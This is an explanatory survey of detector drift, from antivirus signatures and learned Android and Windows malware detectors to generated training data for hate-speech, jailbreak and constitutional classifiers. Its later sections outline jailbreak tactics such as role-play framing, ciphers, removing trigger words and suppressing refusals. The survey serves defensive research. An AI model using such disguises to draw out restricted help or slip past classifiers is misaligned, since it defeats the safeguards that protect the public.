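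Two AV-Comparatives tests from March 2014 can be used to compare individual products. In the *File Detection Test March 2014* (2014), products with updates and cloud access scanned 125,977 samples already circulating. In the *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014), products that received no updates after 7 March had to detect 1,200 new samples offline, with behaviour monitoring switched on. The testers gave half credit when a product left the decision to the user.

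| Product | Circulating malware, updated and online | New malware, frozen and offline | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 99.8% | 97% | 9 |
| Fortinet | 99.6% | 66% | 2 |
| Bitdefender | 99.5% | 98% | 3 |
| ESET | 98.8% | 90% | 1 |
| AVG | 97.5% | 74% | 9 |
| AhnLab | 89.0% | 57% | 16 |

Kaspersky and Fortinet were 0.2 percentage points apart on circulating malware but 31 points apart on new malware, so a buyer who saw only the first column would have had no reason to prefer either. The false-alarm figures come from the test with cloud access, which helps suppress false alarms, so the frozen products might have raised more. A small extra check of behaviour monitoring on 200 popular programs found no false alarms.

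### What Symantec declared dead

In May 2014 Brian Dye, Symantec's senior vice president for information security, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead" and that the company did not think of it as a moneymaker. Hackett (2014) reports in *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* that antivirus products still brought in more than 40% of Symantec's revenue, but those sales were declining. The company had dismissed its chief executive in March, and soon after Dye's remark it announced two new services to help businesses detect intrusions. Dye then told Hackett he had meant that "the era of antivirus-only is over".

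Dye estimated that traditional methods caught somewhat more than 45% of threats, which PBS reported as about 55% of attacks getting through. This is hard to reconcile with a 99% detection rate unless the two figures describe different attacks. Tests with current definitions use files that vendors have had time to collect, but some customers of companies like Symantec face malware written for a single target. Schneier on Security's *New York Times Hacked by China* (2013) recounts an intrusion in which attackers installed 45 pieces of custom malware over three months. The newspaper used Symantec's products and found only one case in which they had identified any of the malware.

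Most people faced less determined attackers. Schneier on Security's *Is Antivirus Dead?* (2014) accepts that antivirus fails against malware designed to bypass it, but credits it with stopping the unsophisticated attacks that make up the internet's "background radiation". Krebs on Security notes that some criminals did not use a crypting service, or used a bad one, and that antivirus often recognised a new variant because it resembled an older threat.

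Signatures remained useful against malware that vendors had already collected and variants that kept enough of the same code, but matching failed as the sole defence against unseen malware. Attackers could test a file against every scanner and release it only when nothing matched, which worked against both exact signatures and heuristics that examined the file. Faster updates shortened the time a new file went unrecognised but could not eliminate it, because a vendor needed a sample to make a signature, and by then the file had usually reached its first victims.

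## 2010s to 2025: learned malware detectors that lost accuracy over time

During the 2010s, researchers and antivirus companies increasingly trained classifiers on labelled files instead of relying only on stored patterns. Published detectors for Android malware reached F1 scores of up to 0.99, but many of these scores came from tests that gave the detector information it could not have had in real use. The scores of two well-known detectors fell by more than a third when researchers removed that information.

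### What a learned detector reads

Most learned detectors work from a list of measurements, called features, rather than from the whole file. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, used the two main kinds. Static features can be read from a file without running it, and include the text it contains, the system functions it can call and short sequences of its bytes. Dynamic features record what the program does in a sandbox, an isolated computer where malware can run safely. The team ran each program in a sandbox for up to five minutes and recorded behavior such as which files it opened and which settings it changed.

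DREBIN, a widely studied Android malware detector, uses only static features, such as the permissions an app requests and the network addresses in its code. Training gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature points towards malware. The detector adds up the weights of the features an app has and flags the app if the total is high enough.

Such a detector might catch families it was not trained on because different kinds of malware often have to do similar things. Dambra and colleagues found that changes to the Windows registry, which stores the system's settings, helped to separate malware from clean programs but hardly helped to tell one family from another. They think this is because many families change the same settings, either to run when the computer starts or to turn off its defences.

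But training also gives weight to differences that may not last. In the static detector, byte sequences accounted for 51% of the measured importance of all features. Dambra and colleagues describe this kind of evidence as signature-like, so the detector had partly recreated a list of signatures without an analyst writing one.

### Training on the future

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) investigated how much the usual tests overstated the performance of Android malware detectors. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as clean if none did, and they excluded apps flagged by one to three.

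Most researchers had divided their apps at random, often into ten groups, each used once as the test set. If a new malware family appeared in November 2016, a random split would put some of its apps in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector could recognise the test apps by their similarity to the training apps. A detector in use that October could not have learned from any of them.

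Some researchers had also taken their malware and their clean apps from different years. If the clean apps are newer, they may use Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. The detector can then score well by telling new apps from old ones. A harmful-content classifier might similarly learn to recognise the prose of the model that generated its synthetic attacks.

An unrealistically high share of malware also inflates F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, because precision rises as malware becomes more common. Malware makes up an estimated 6% to 19% of Android apps, but the detector MaMaDroid achieved its best published F1, 0.99, on data that was 86% malware. A program that flags every app scores 0.95 if 90% of the test apps are malware, and 0.18 if 10% are. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained detectors on older apps and tested them on newer ones,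 with 90% malware in both sets, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, so neither did much better than flagging everything.

They proposed three rules for a fair test:

- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- In each test period, the malware and the clean apps must come from the same dates.
- The share of malware in the test must match its share in real use.

The first rule follows the same principle as antivirus tests with frozen definitions. The table gives F1 scores for training and test sets that were each 10% malware.

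| How the researchers divided the apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and clean apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Most of the loss came from missed malware. Over the two test years, DREBIN detected an average of 48% of the malware and MaMaDroid 20%, while about three quarters of the apps that each classifier flagged were malicious.

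Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) suggest one reason for the loss of accuracy in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study. If a few families dominate the training set, a detector may learn the features of those families instead of broader characteristics of malware. Those features become useless when other families take over. A learned detector, like one that relies on literal matching, can therefore fail when the features it uses stop being typical of malware. The time-ordered tests do not show how much of the loss this explains, because clean apps and Android itself were changing too.

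### Area under time

A single score for a two-year test hides when a detector got worse. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore calculated the score separately for each month and then combined the results in a measure called area under time, or AUT. For a score f measured in N successive periods, it is:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

This is the trapezoid rule, which counts the first and last scores half as much as the ones between them. If a detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40 in four successive quarters, the averages of neighbouring quarters are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.45. The AUT is the mean of those three averages, 0.62.

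A detector that scored 0.62 in every quarter would have the same AUT as the first detector, which starts at 0.90. An operator who could retrain each quarter should prefer the first detector because of its higher starting score, though an operator who could never retrain might prefer the steady one.

Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58, and a neural network using the same features had 0.64. When Kan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 259,230 apps, testing over four years, the network lost its advantage, with an AUT of 0.49 to DREBIN's 0.50. DREBIN's AUT fell from 0.72 in the first year to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two.

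Detectors outside Android held up better over time. Kan and colleagues measured an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months for a Windows malware detector and 0.97 over ten weeks for a PDF malware detector. They suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android, though ten weeks may be too short to show much drift.

### Families left out of training

A test that orders files by date mixes new versions of old malware families with entirely new families. Dambra and colleagues tested new families separately by training detectors on 670 families of Windows malware and testing them on 18,000 files from 1,500 others. These files were all malware, so the table compares detection rates. In the test on familiar families, each detector also flagged roughly 4% of clean files.

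| Features | Familiar families | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.7% | 81.5% |
| Dynamic | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Both | 93.4% | 90.8% |

On malware families that were not in their training data, the share of malware that the static detector missed rose from 4.3% to 18.5%, while the dynamic detector did as well as before. This fits the idea that new malware often behaves like old malware even when its code looks different. But on another 16,500 malicious files, which antivirus companies had given only generic names, the dynamic detector's detection rate fell to 80.5%, while the static detector still caught 94.3%.

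How evenly the training files were spread across families also mattered. Dambra and colleagues trained a second set of detectors on the same 670 families, but with a single file from many families and dozens from a few. The new static detector looked as good as the first when tested on the same uneven mix, catching 96.0% of malware, but it caught only 65.3% of malware from unseen families. The uneven training set also had less than a third as many malicious files as the first, which may explain part of the difference. A generator that produced mostly a few kinds of attack could create a similarly uneven training set.

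In other experiments, detectors coped well with new families. *Peeler* (2021) describes a ransomware detector that monitors events in the core of the operating system and caught 67 of 70 samples from more than 24 families absent from its training. Ransomware may be an unusually favourable case, because any program that holds files to ransom has to encrypt or lock them. In *Neurlux* (2019), a detector that reads records of program behaviour caught all 346 samples of the one family left out of training. That family's name, Trojan.Viz.Gen.1, looks like a generic label, so close relatives may have stayed in the training set under other names.

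A detector's accuracy on one malware family is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *Phantomware* (2026) tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, on 57 families. The training set of about 44,500 malicious files included only five samples of each family, and the test used the family's ten newest samples. MalConv caught all ten in 34 families but missed between one and nine in the other 23, so training on a few samples of a family did not guarantee that it would catch newer ones.

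### Labelling a few apps each month

Developers can update an out-of-date detector by adding new examples to its training set, but someone has to label them, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 a day. The usual compromise is active learning, in which analysts label only the new apps the detector is least certain about and developers then retrain it. Labelling 1% of apps each month, 709 in all, raised DREBIN's AUT over two years from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 raised it to 0.82, so labelling 1% achieved more than half of the gain from labelling every app.

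Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tried to improve the choice of apps to label. Their first detector was trained on apps from 2012, and its F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They then trained a neural network to represent each app as a point. Training pulls members of one malware family as close together as possible, keeps different malware families within a looser distance of each other, and pushes clean apps at least twice that distance away from malware. This is meant to place new malware families nearer to other malware than to clean apps. The method gives labelling priority to apps that lie between the two groups, where their nearest neighbours have conflicting labels.

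Without updates, a detector missed an average of 38% of malware over the years that followed. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14%, while Chen and colleagues' method missed 9% and produced fewer false positives. With 50 labels a month, their method matched what earlier methods achieved with 400. But on apps from 2020 and 2021, it still missed 28% with 200 labels a month. The researchers took the labels from later antivirus results rather than from analysts, and these labels are probably more reliable than an analyst's immediate judgement.

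In June 2014, both Chen and colleagues' detector and the best earlier one missed every sample of a ransomware family called Mecor. The new method selected some of these samples for labelling, and its F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 the next month. The earlier method selected none, presumably because its detector classified them as clean with high confidence, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year. As with signatures, even the better method needed a labelled sample from the new family before it could detect that family.

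Developers have tried to do without the analysts. Chen and colleagues mention DroidEvolver, which retrained itself on its own predictions. Researchers later found that its mistakes soon contaminated its training data. Active learning is still the main remedy for drift in malware detection, according to *Trident* (2026).

### Larger tests in 2025

Two large collections published in 2025 show that the problem persists. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gathered more than a million Android apps dating from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on those from the first two years. Their best detector had an F1 of 0.97 on apps from the same two years, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on later ones, though the scores varied widely from year to year. The share of malware it missed rose from 2% to 64%, while its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, so tracking false alarms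 would not have revealed the decline. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) points out that measuring missed malware requires correct labels, which usually arrive late.

*EMBER2024* covers a shorter period but tests several kinds of difficulty separately. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files over 64 weeks, most of them Windows programs. They trained a detector on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the last 12. It had an AUC above 0.99 and caught 94.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, so drift over those 12 weeks did it little harm.

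They then tested the same detector on 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from training, mixed with 303,000 clean files. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90, compared with more than 0.99 in the main test. This measure is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls and the detector catches more of the malware. Part of the drop occurred because malware made up half of the main test but less than 1% of this one, which lowers precision even if the detector separates malware from clean files equally well. Random scoring would have given about 0.01, so the detector clearly recognised much of the new malware.

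A detector trained in the same way did far worse on 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had detected at first. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.57, even though malware was more than twice as common in this test as in the test of new families, which should have raised the figure. Drift cannot be the main reason for the low score, because Joyce and colleagues drew these files from all 64 weeks, including the 52 that supplied the training data. Many of the antivirus products that missed the files use machine learning as well as signatures.

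## 2021 to 2024: language models begin to write the harmful training examples

Machine-learning malware detectors lost accuracy unless people kept labelling new samples. Developers of harmful-content classifiers also needed labelled examples, but from about 2021 they could have a language model write them. Most early experiments dealt with hate speech and other abuse. Collections of real abuse already existed, so researchers could compare generated examples with ones people had written.

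### Why real examples run short

Hate speech makes up a small share of what people post. Wullach, Adler and Minkov (2021), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, used five public collections of 6,000 to 53,000 labelled posts, some with only about 1,000 hateful ones. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar difficulty with OpenAI's moderation classifier and the use of active learning to find rare events.

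The collections also shrink because users and platforms delete abusive posts. Twitter let researchers share only post IDs, and *ToxiCraft* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 40% of the harmful posts in some collections could no longer be retrieved. Sharing the text itself can expose the people who wrote it. For *Don't Augment, Rewrite?* (Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli, 2024), an annotator searched for posts that were still online, using only their wording, and found about 60% of them. *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection* (Casula, 2024) adds that labelling abuse can harm annotators psychologically.

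A company that wants to stop people from using its model to develop weapons may have no real examples of such attempts. If it waits for some, the first attackers get through. The constitutional classifiers of January 2025 were a response to this kind of problem.

### Fine-tuning a generator on real posts

For each collection, Wullach and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the hateful posts and another on the rest. Each copy then wrote short posts without any prompt. The first copy's output was not always hateful, so the researchers scored it with a classifier trained on the original posts and discarded about two thirds. This filter probably removed some of the most useful examples, since it rejected any hateful post that the classifier failed to recognise. They then trained classifiers on the real posts together with up to 240,000 generated ones, half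 of them hateful.

The researchers first tested classifiers on posts held back from the same collection. Training with 240,000 generated posts raised F1 by an average of 10% for BERT, a language model often used for classification, and by 13% and 3% for two related models. Even 10,000 generated posts helped more on average than all the human-labelled posts from the other four collections. This may be because the generated posts imitated the collection that supplied the test.

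In a harder test, the classifier was trained on four collections and tested on the fifth. Adding generated posts to the training data raised BERT's F1 from 0.51 to 0.56 on one collection of tweets and from 0.54 to 0.59 on posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. On a third collection, F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.66, but this overstates the improvement. The detection rate rose from 44% to 93%, while precision fell from 67% to 51%. Since 40% of the posts in that collection were hateful, these figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 14% to about 60%. Flagging every post would have given an F1 of 0.57. The average gains published for this test are unreliable, because the starting scores for one collection are identical to those in the easier test.

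Casula and Tonelli (2023), in *Generation-Based Data Augmentation for Offensive Language Detection*, tried the method on four collections and found its benefits inconsistent. They started with 500 or 2,000 human-labelled posts, added 2,000 generated by GPT-2 and averaged ten runs. They compared this with oversampling, which shows the classifier some of the original posts more than once. With 500 posts from one collection, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for offensive and inoffensive posts) was 0.655 without additions, 0.716 with generated posts and 0.725 with oversampling. With 2,000 posts, it was 0.77 with or without generated ones.

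If repeating old posts works as well as writing new ones, the new wording is probably not what helped. This does not refute the 2021 results, because Casula and Tonelli added far fewer generated posts. They also found that adding GPT-2's posts to one collection moved a common swear word from the 10,203rd most informative sign of offensive text to the 4th. With the added posts, classifiers that started with 500 posts became worse at recognising harmless uses of slurs, such as when a group uses a reclaimed word for itself.

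Generated examples seem to help most when real ones are scarcest. *Text generation for dataset augmentation in security classification tasks* (2023) reports that the advantage of adding GPT-3 text grew once fewer than 10% of the original offensive examples remained. That is encouraging for a new harm domain, although these experiments still used some real examples.

### Prompting a model with examples

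Researchers could show GPT-3 examples of what they wanted instead of retraining it. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used it to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half intended to be toxic and half harmless. They collected 20 to 50 example sentences of each kind for each group, partly by picking the best of GPT-3's own output, and used samples of them as prompts. About 98% of the statements GPT-3 then wrote contained no profanity, so a classifier could not learn to detect them from swear words.

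For about 14,000 statements, they also used an existing classifier to make the text harder to classify. GPT-3 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their program ranked possible continuations by:

0.5 × log(probability according to GPT-3) + 0.5 × log(probability of the wrong label according to the classifier)

For a toxic prompt, the second term favoured wording that the classifier rated harmless, and for a harmless prompt, wording that it rated toxic.

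Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained two existing classifiers further on ToxiGen and measured their AUC on text written by people and by GPT-3.

| Test data | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | ToxDectRoBERTa before | ToxDectRoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (human) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (human) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate (human) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
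| ToxiGen (GPT-3) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Training on GPT-3's text improved detection of human-written hate speech in every case, but it improved detection of GPT-3's text far more. The human collections define hate differently, which may explain some of the gap. Still, testing only on held-out text from GPT-3 would have made these classifiers look nearly perfect.

Many of the labels the classifiers learned from were also wrong, because they came from the prompt rather than from a person's judgement of the generated statement. In a sample that people checked, 67.7% of the statements from toxic prompts were toxic, and with the adversarial method only 40.3% were. Some later users therefore used only selected statements. *Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) describes a test set of 1,608 statements, drawn from ToxiGen's human-annotated portion after removing those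 that had low toxicity scores or that annotators disagreed on.

Hui and colleagues found that simple prompts without examples produced too little variety. Their system has GPT-4 identify what makes a few real examples harmful, then write new ones that vary in features such as tone, swearing, irony and country.

### Paraphrasing and translating

Another approach rewords a real example while keeping its meaning. *Neural Models for Offensive Language Detection* (2021) describes back-translation, in which a program translates an offensive tweet into another language and back. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (2023) proposes adapting hate speech from a language with many examples to one with few.

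Casula and colleagues asked Llama-2, Meta's openly available model, to reword two collections of posts, and trained classifiers only on the reworded texts. On test posts from the same collection, these classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on the originals. One classifier, trained on paraphrases of the first collection and tested on the second, had an F1 for abuse of 0.42, compared with 0.26 for training on the originals. In the opposite direction, the gain was only about 0.01. Casula and colleagues suggest that rewording removed words peculiar to the first collection. Because each harmful example was a reworded real post, the method cannot supply examples for a domain that has no real posts.

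### Recombining tactics from real chats

Jailbreaks are harder to generate than hate speech because a classifier must learn the disguise as well as the harmful subject. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers collected disguises from ordinary chatbot users. They searched two public conversation logs and kept about 16,850 prompts that a moderation filter had flagged and that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and defined 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 look for those tactics and any others in all the prompts. It found 105,438 instances, which a program grouped into about 5,700 clusters of similar tactics. For example, some users opened with a content warning, and others presented the harmful request as a joke.

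The researchers used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of about 262,000 prompts with responses. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests and as many harmless ones that resembled them. GPT-4 and another model, Mixtral, then rewrote harmful requests, applying two to seven randomly chosen tactics to each. The dataset also contains 78,706 harmless requests disguised in similar ways.

The researchers used the data to train a chat model to refuse harmful requests, a task related to training a classifier. They tested the model on new disguised prompts made by the same method.

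| Safety data added to training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmful requests, plain and disguised | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests helped only a little against disguised ones. After training on all four kinds of example, almost no attacks succeeded, but the test attacks drew on the same pool of tactics as the training data. The result therefore shows that the model could detect new combinations and wordings of those tactics, but not that it could detect new kinds of attack. The success rate of a separate set of jailbreaks written by people fell from 66% to 14%. Some of these may also have used tactics already in the training data, since chatbot users often copy well-known jailbreaks.

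### How one generator can narrow a dataset

A language model can write hundreds of thousands of examples that vary less than a few thousand human ones. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that as the amount of text increased, vocabulary grew much more slowly in synthetic text than in human text, whichever model wrote it. Toxic text shows the same tendency. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›* (2025), Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko had several models add insults to neutral sentences. One model used its most frequent swear word 15,413 times, while the most frequent one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

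Pletenev and colleagues trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely, and every model trained on generated text did worse than the one trained on human text. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the generated text, but their counts support that only weakly. The generator that used the fewest different insults, 293, produced a better rewriting model than a smaller version of the same generator that used 342. Generation also does not always reduce variety. Casula and colleagues' paraphrases scored higher than the original posts on one measure of varied vocabulary, probably because the originals came from many different people.

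Each generator also has a recognisable style. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and still more than 90% of the time after another model had rephrased or translated the texts. Classifiers could barely distinguish texts written by the same model under different settings for how randomly it picks words. A developer who makes a generator's output more random may therefore get more varied sentences in much the same style.

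Refusals leave a different kind of gap in the training data. *The Parrot Dilemma* (2023) reports that Llama-2 could not be used to generate data for an offensiveness task, and *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 were still reluctant to write explicitly toxic text. Refusals can also end up in the dataset, and *SynthDetoxM* (2025) needed a separately trained classifier to remove them. Models presumably refuse the worst requests most often, so the missing examples would be the ones a filter most needs. Developers can avoid this by using a model without refusal training or by suppressing refusals, as Pletenev and colleagues did by altering their models' internal activations. *ToxiLab* (2024) reports that fine-tuning open models made their toxic output more reliable and more diverse.

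A generator may also leave out tactics that nobody described to it. *WildTeaming at Scale* compared its method, which builds attacks from users' tactics, with PAIR, in which a language model devises and revises its own attacks. Against one chat model, PAIR succeeded on slightly more of the 159 harmful requests, but its successful attacks used 27 kinds of tactic, compared with 55 for the method based on users' tactics. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave models invented user profiles and descriptions of trolling strategies. Four existing detectors caught an average of 13.5% of the resulting comments, compared with 24% and 29% of the comments in two earlier trolling collections. More detailed instructions can thus produce text that is harder to detect, though Lee and colleagues did not test whether training detectors on it would help.

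Datasets can also make harmful requests too easy to recognise. AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections widely used to test whether chat models refuse harmful requests, contain many trigger words, which are openly sinister expressions, such as "without getting caught", that a careful attacker would avoid. The requests are also repetitive. In AdvBench, more than 70% have a similarity score above 0.9 with another request, and more than 11% are near-duplicates.

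Trigger words strongly affect benchmark results. In tests published in 2026, a range of chat models gave harmful and usable answers to about 4% of AdvBench requests and 11% of HarmBench requests, after close duplicates were removed. When a language model rewrote the requests to remove the trigger words but keep the intent, the figures rose to about 88% and 81%. The rewriting often also moved the request into a game or story, which is itself a jailbreak tactic, so trigger words may not account for the whole increase. A classifier trained on similar requests could learn the trigger words, much as an antivirus scanner stored a virus author's name.

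### Writing variants before anyone uses them

However, a developer can describe an attack to a language model and get thousands of variants before anyone has used it, whereas an antivirus analyst had to obtain a virus to extract a signature from it. In the earlier example of the detective-novel chatbot, the publisher could generate a thousand prompts that ask for the murderer's name one letter at a time before any reader had tried this.

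The developer can also ask for harmless examples that resemble the attacks, such as readers' questions about word puzzles. Signature writers could only check for false alarms afterwards. In the WildJailbreak experiments, the model trained without harmless examples refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. ToxiGen includes similar numbers of toxic and harmless statements about each group to prevent such false alarms. In one earlier collection, more than 93% of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were toxic, so a classifier could do well by treating the mention itself as hateful. Using the same generator for both harmful and harmless examples also makes it much harder for a classifier to tell them apart by the generator's style.

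WildJailbreak's tactics came from thousands of real users. For a harm that nobody has yet attempted, there are no such users to draw on, so a developer has to supply descriptions of the attacks or rely on the generator to invent them.

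## January 2025: classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic wanted to stop people from using its Claude language models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company wrote rules for what to block, had a language model generate examples from them, and trained two classifiers on those examples.

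Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on most harmful questions in a domain. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without scientific training would need detailed and correct help with nearly all of them. Suppose the process has 50 steps and a novice with an unrestricted model has a 95% chance of completing each one. The novice then finishes about 8% of the time. If worse answers reduce the chance to 77% per step, the novice finishes about twice in a million attempts. They based the 77% figure on the results of their most successful attacker. They offer the calculation only as an illustration, since real steps are not independent and a novice can ask again after a mistake.

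### From written rules to examples

The rules are lists in plain English, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. The list of restricted content for chemical weapons covers acquiring, producing and delivering certain internationally controlled chemicals. The longer list of permitted content includes ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of cleaning products, and everyday requests, such as how to make a sandwich. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as how to make a fake ID, because these classifiers had to detect only one kind of harm.

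A helpful-only model, which Anthropic has trained to help but not to refuse, writes requests for every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another language model finds and removes the refusals.

The next step is augmentation, which changes the form of an example but keeps its meaning and label. Programs and language models translate the text, paraphrase it, vary the instructions that precede the conversation, or rewrite it in the style of a known jailbreak. They also combine these changes.

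Sharma and colleagues sometimes added examples from automated red teaming, in which one language model attacks another to find its weaknesses. They gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it outline a long conversation, then fill in each stage. Many of the attacks that seemed to succeed had drifted away from the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse, so the researchers kept only attacks that drew out much the same information as an unrestricted model gave when asked directly. They balanced these with a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as how civilians can protect themselves.

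When the researchers used these added examples, they generally made up less than 2% of the training data, and the classifiers behind the best-known result did not use them. In early experiments, the harmless questions had been too close to the restricted categories and had blurred the distinction. Most of the variety in the disguises therefore came from augmentation. Both methods started from techniques that people had already described, so the generator mainly supplied new wordings and combinations of known techniques.

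The training data also included a fixed pool of harmless requests and answers from outside contractors. Adding the generator's own harmless examples to this pool improved detection by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues think these examples helped the classifier learn more precisely where harmful content begins. Another possibility is that the classifier may have relied partly on the generator's style without them, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

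### An input classifier and an output classifier

The input classifier is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to read a request and complete a sentence stating whether the request is harmful. It also flags any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or private code, whatever the message contains. Few ordinary users teach a chatbot a cipher, so blocking these attempts presumably stops less legitimate use than an antivirus company would have stopped by blocking every packed file.

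The output classifier reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it, much as an antivirus emulator waited for a virus to decrypt its body. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Training minimises this loss:

L = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed from k = 1 to T

T is the number of tokens in the answer, y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_k is the estimate after the first k tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −log(p_k) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one. It is small when p_k is close to y and large when p_k is far from y. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token. Adding it with weight λ reduces the risk that the classifier fits the labelled examples too closely.

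The estimate combines the score for the latest token with the highest score so far:

p_k = (1 − ω) × s_k + ω × max(s₁, …, s_k)

Here s_k is the score for token k, from 0 to 1. The weight ω rises steadily from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the three-quarter mark.

The highest score is used because the system cannot undo a decision to stop. Suppose an answer has five tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.8. The system stops the answer at the third token. The table shows the sum of the BCE terms for this example, using natural logarithms.

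| The complete answer is | Latest score only (ω = 0) | Highest score so far (ω = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Harmless | 3.5 | 7.2 |

If the answer is harmful, the low scores at the end do no damage, because the user never sees those tokens, and the loss based on the highest score does not penalise them. If the answer is harmless, the one high score has wrongly cut off everything after it, and this loss counts the mistake again at each later token. But this loss can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal, so Sharma and colleagues begin training with the separate scores.

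### Attempts with unfamiliar disguises

To test the method, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They generated jailbreak attempts for ten questions about chemical weapons by combining simple components drawn from published jailbreaks, their own attacks on earlier prototypes, and text transformations such as translation and ciphers. They discarded attempts that failed to draw a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model.

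Of the remaining attempts, 5,681 used components that had not been used to augment the training data. Some were entirely new jailbreaks, and some were designed to get past classifiers. A language model graded each answer against a list of technical details that unrestricted answers usually contain. An attempt counted as successful if its answer covered at least two topics on the list and at least a quarter of what an unrestricted answer typically covered.

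Adding the classifiers to Claude cut the success rate of the held-out attempts from 86% to 4.4%, which would leave about 250 successful attempts. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions.

The classifiers increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Refusals were more common in conversations close to the forbidden subject. In 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% of requests by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU, a broader and easier exam.

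### How new the attempts were

The result is good evidence that training on some disguises can help a classifier detect others, but the held-out attempts were closer to the training data than the word "novel" suggests. Two members of the team developed one library of transformations for both augmentation and evaluation. They kept some transformations out of training, but both sets reflect the same people's idea of what a jailbreak looks like.

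The subject was also the same, and there were only ten questions, with an average of 568 attempts each. The published error bars treat the attempts as independent, although many were disguised versions of the same question. Sharma and colleagues report one overall detection rate for the held-out attempts, so a transformation could have usually succeeded on some of the questions without this being visible in the results.

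The held-out attempts were also new mainly to the input classifier. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier did better on them than on the familiar attempts, and they suggest two reasons. An unfamiliar request can still produce a familiar answer, and these disguises often made Claude's answers worse, which may have made the answers look more suspicious.

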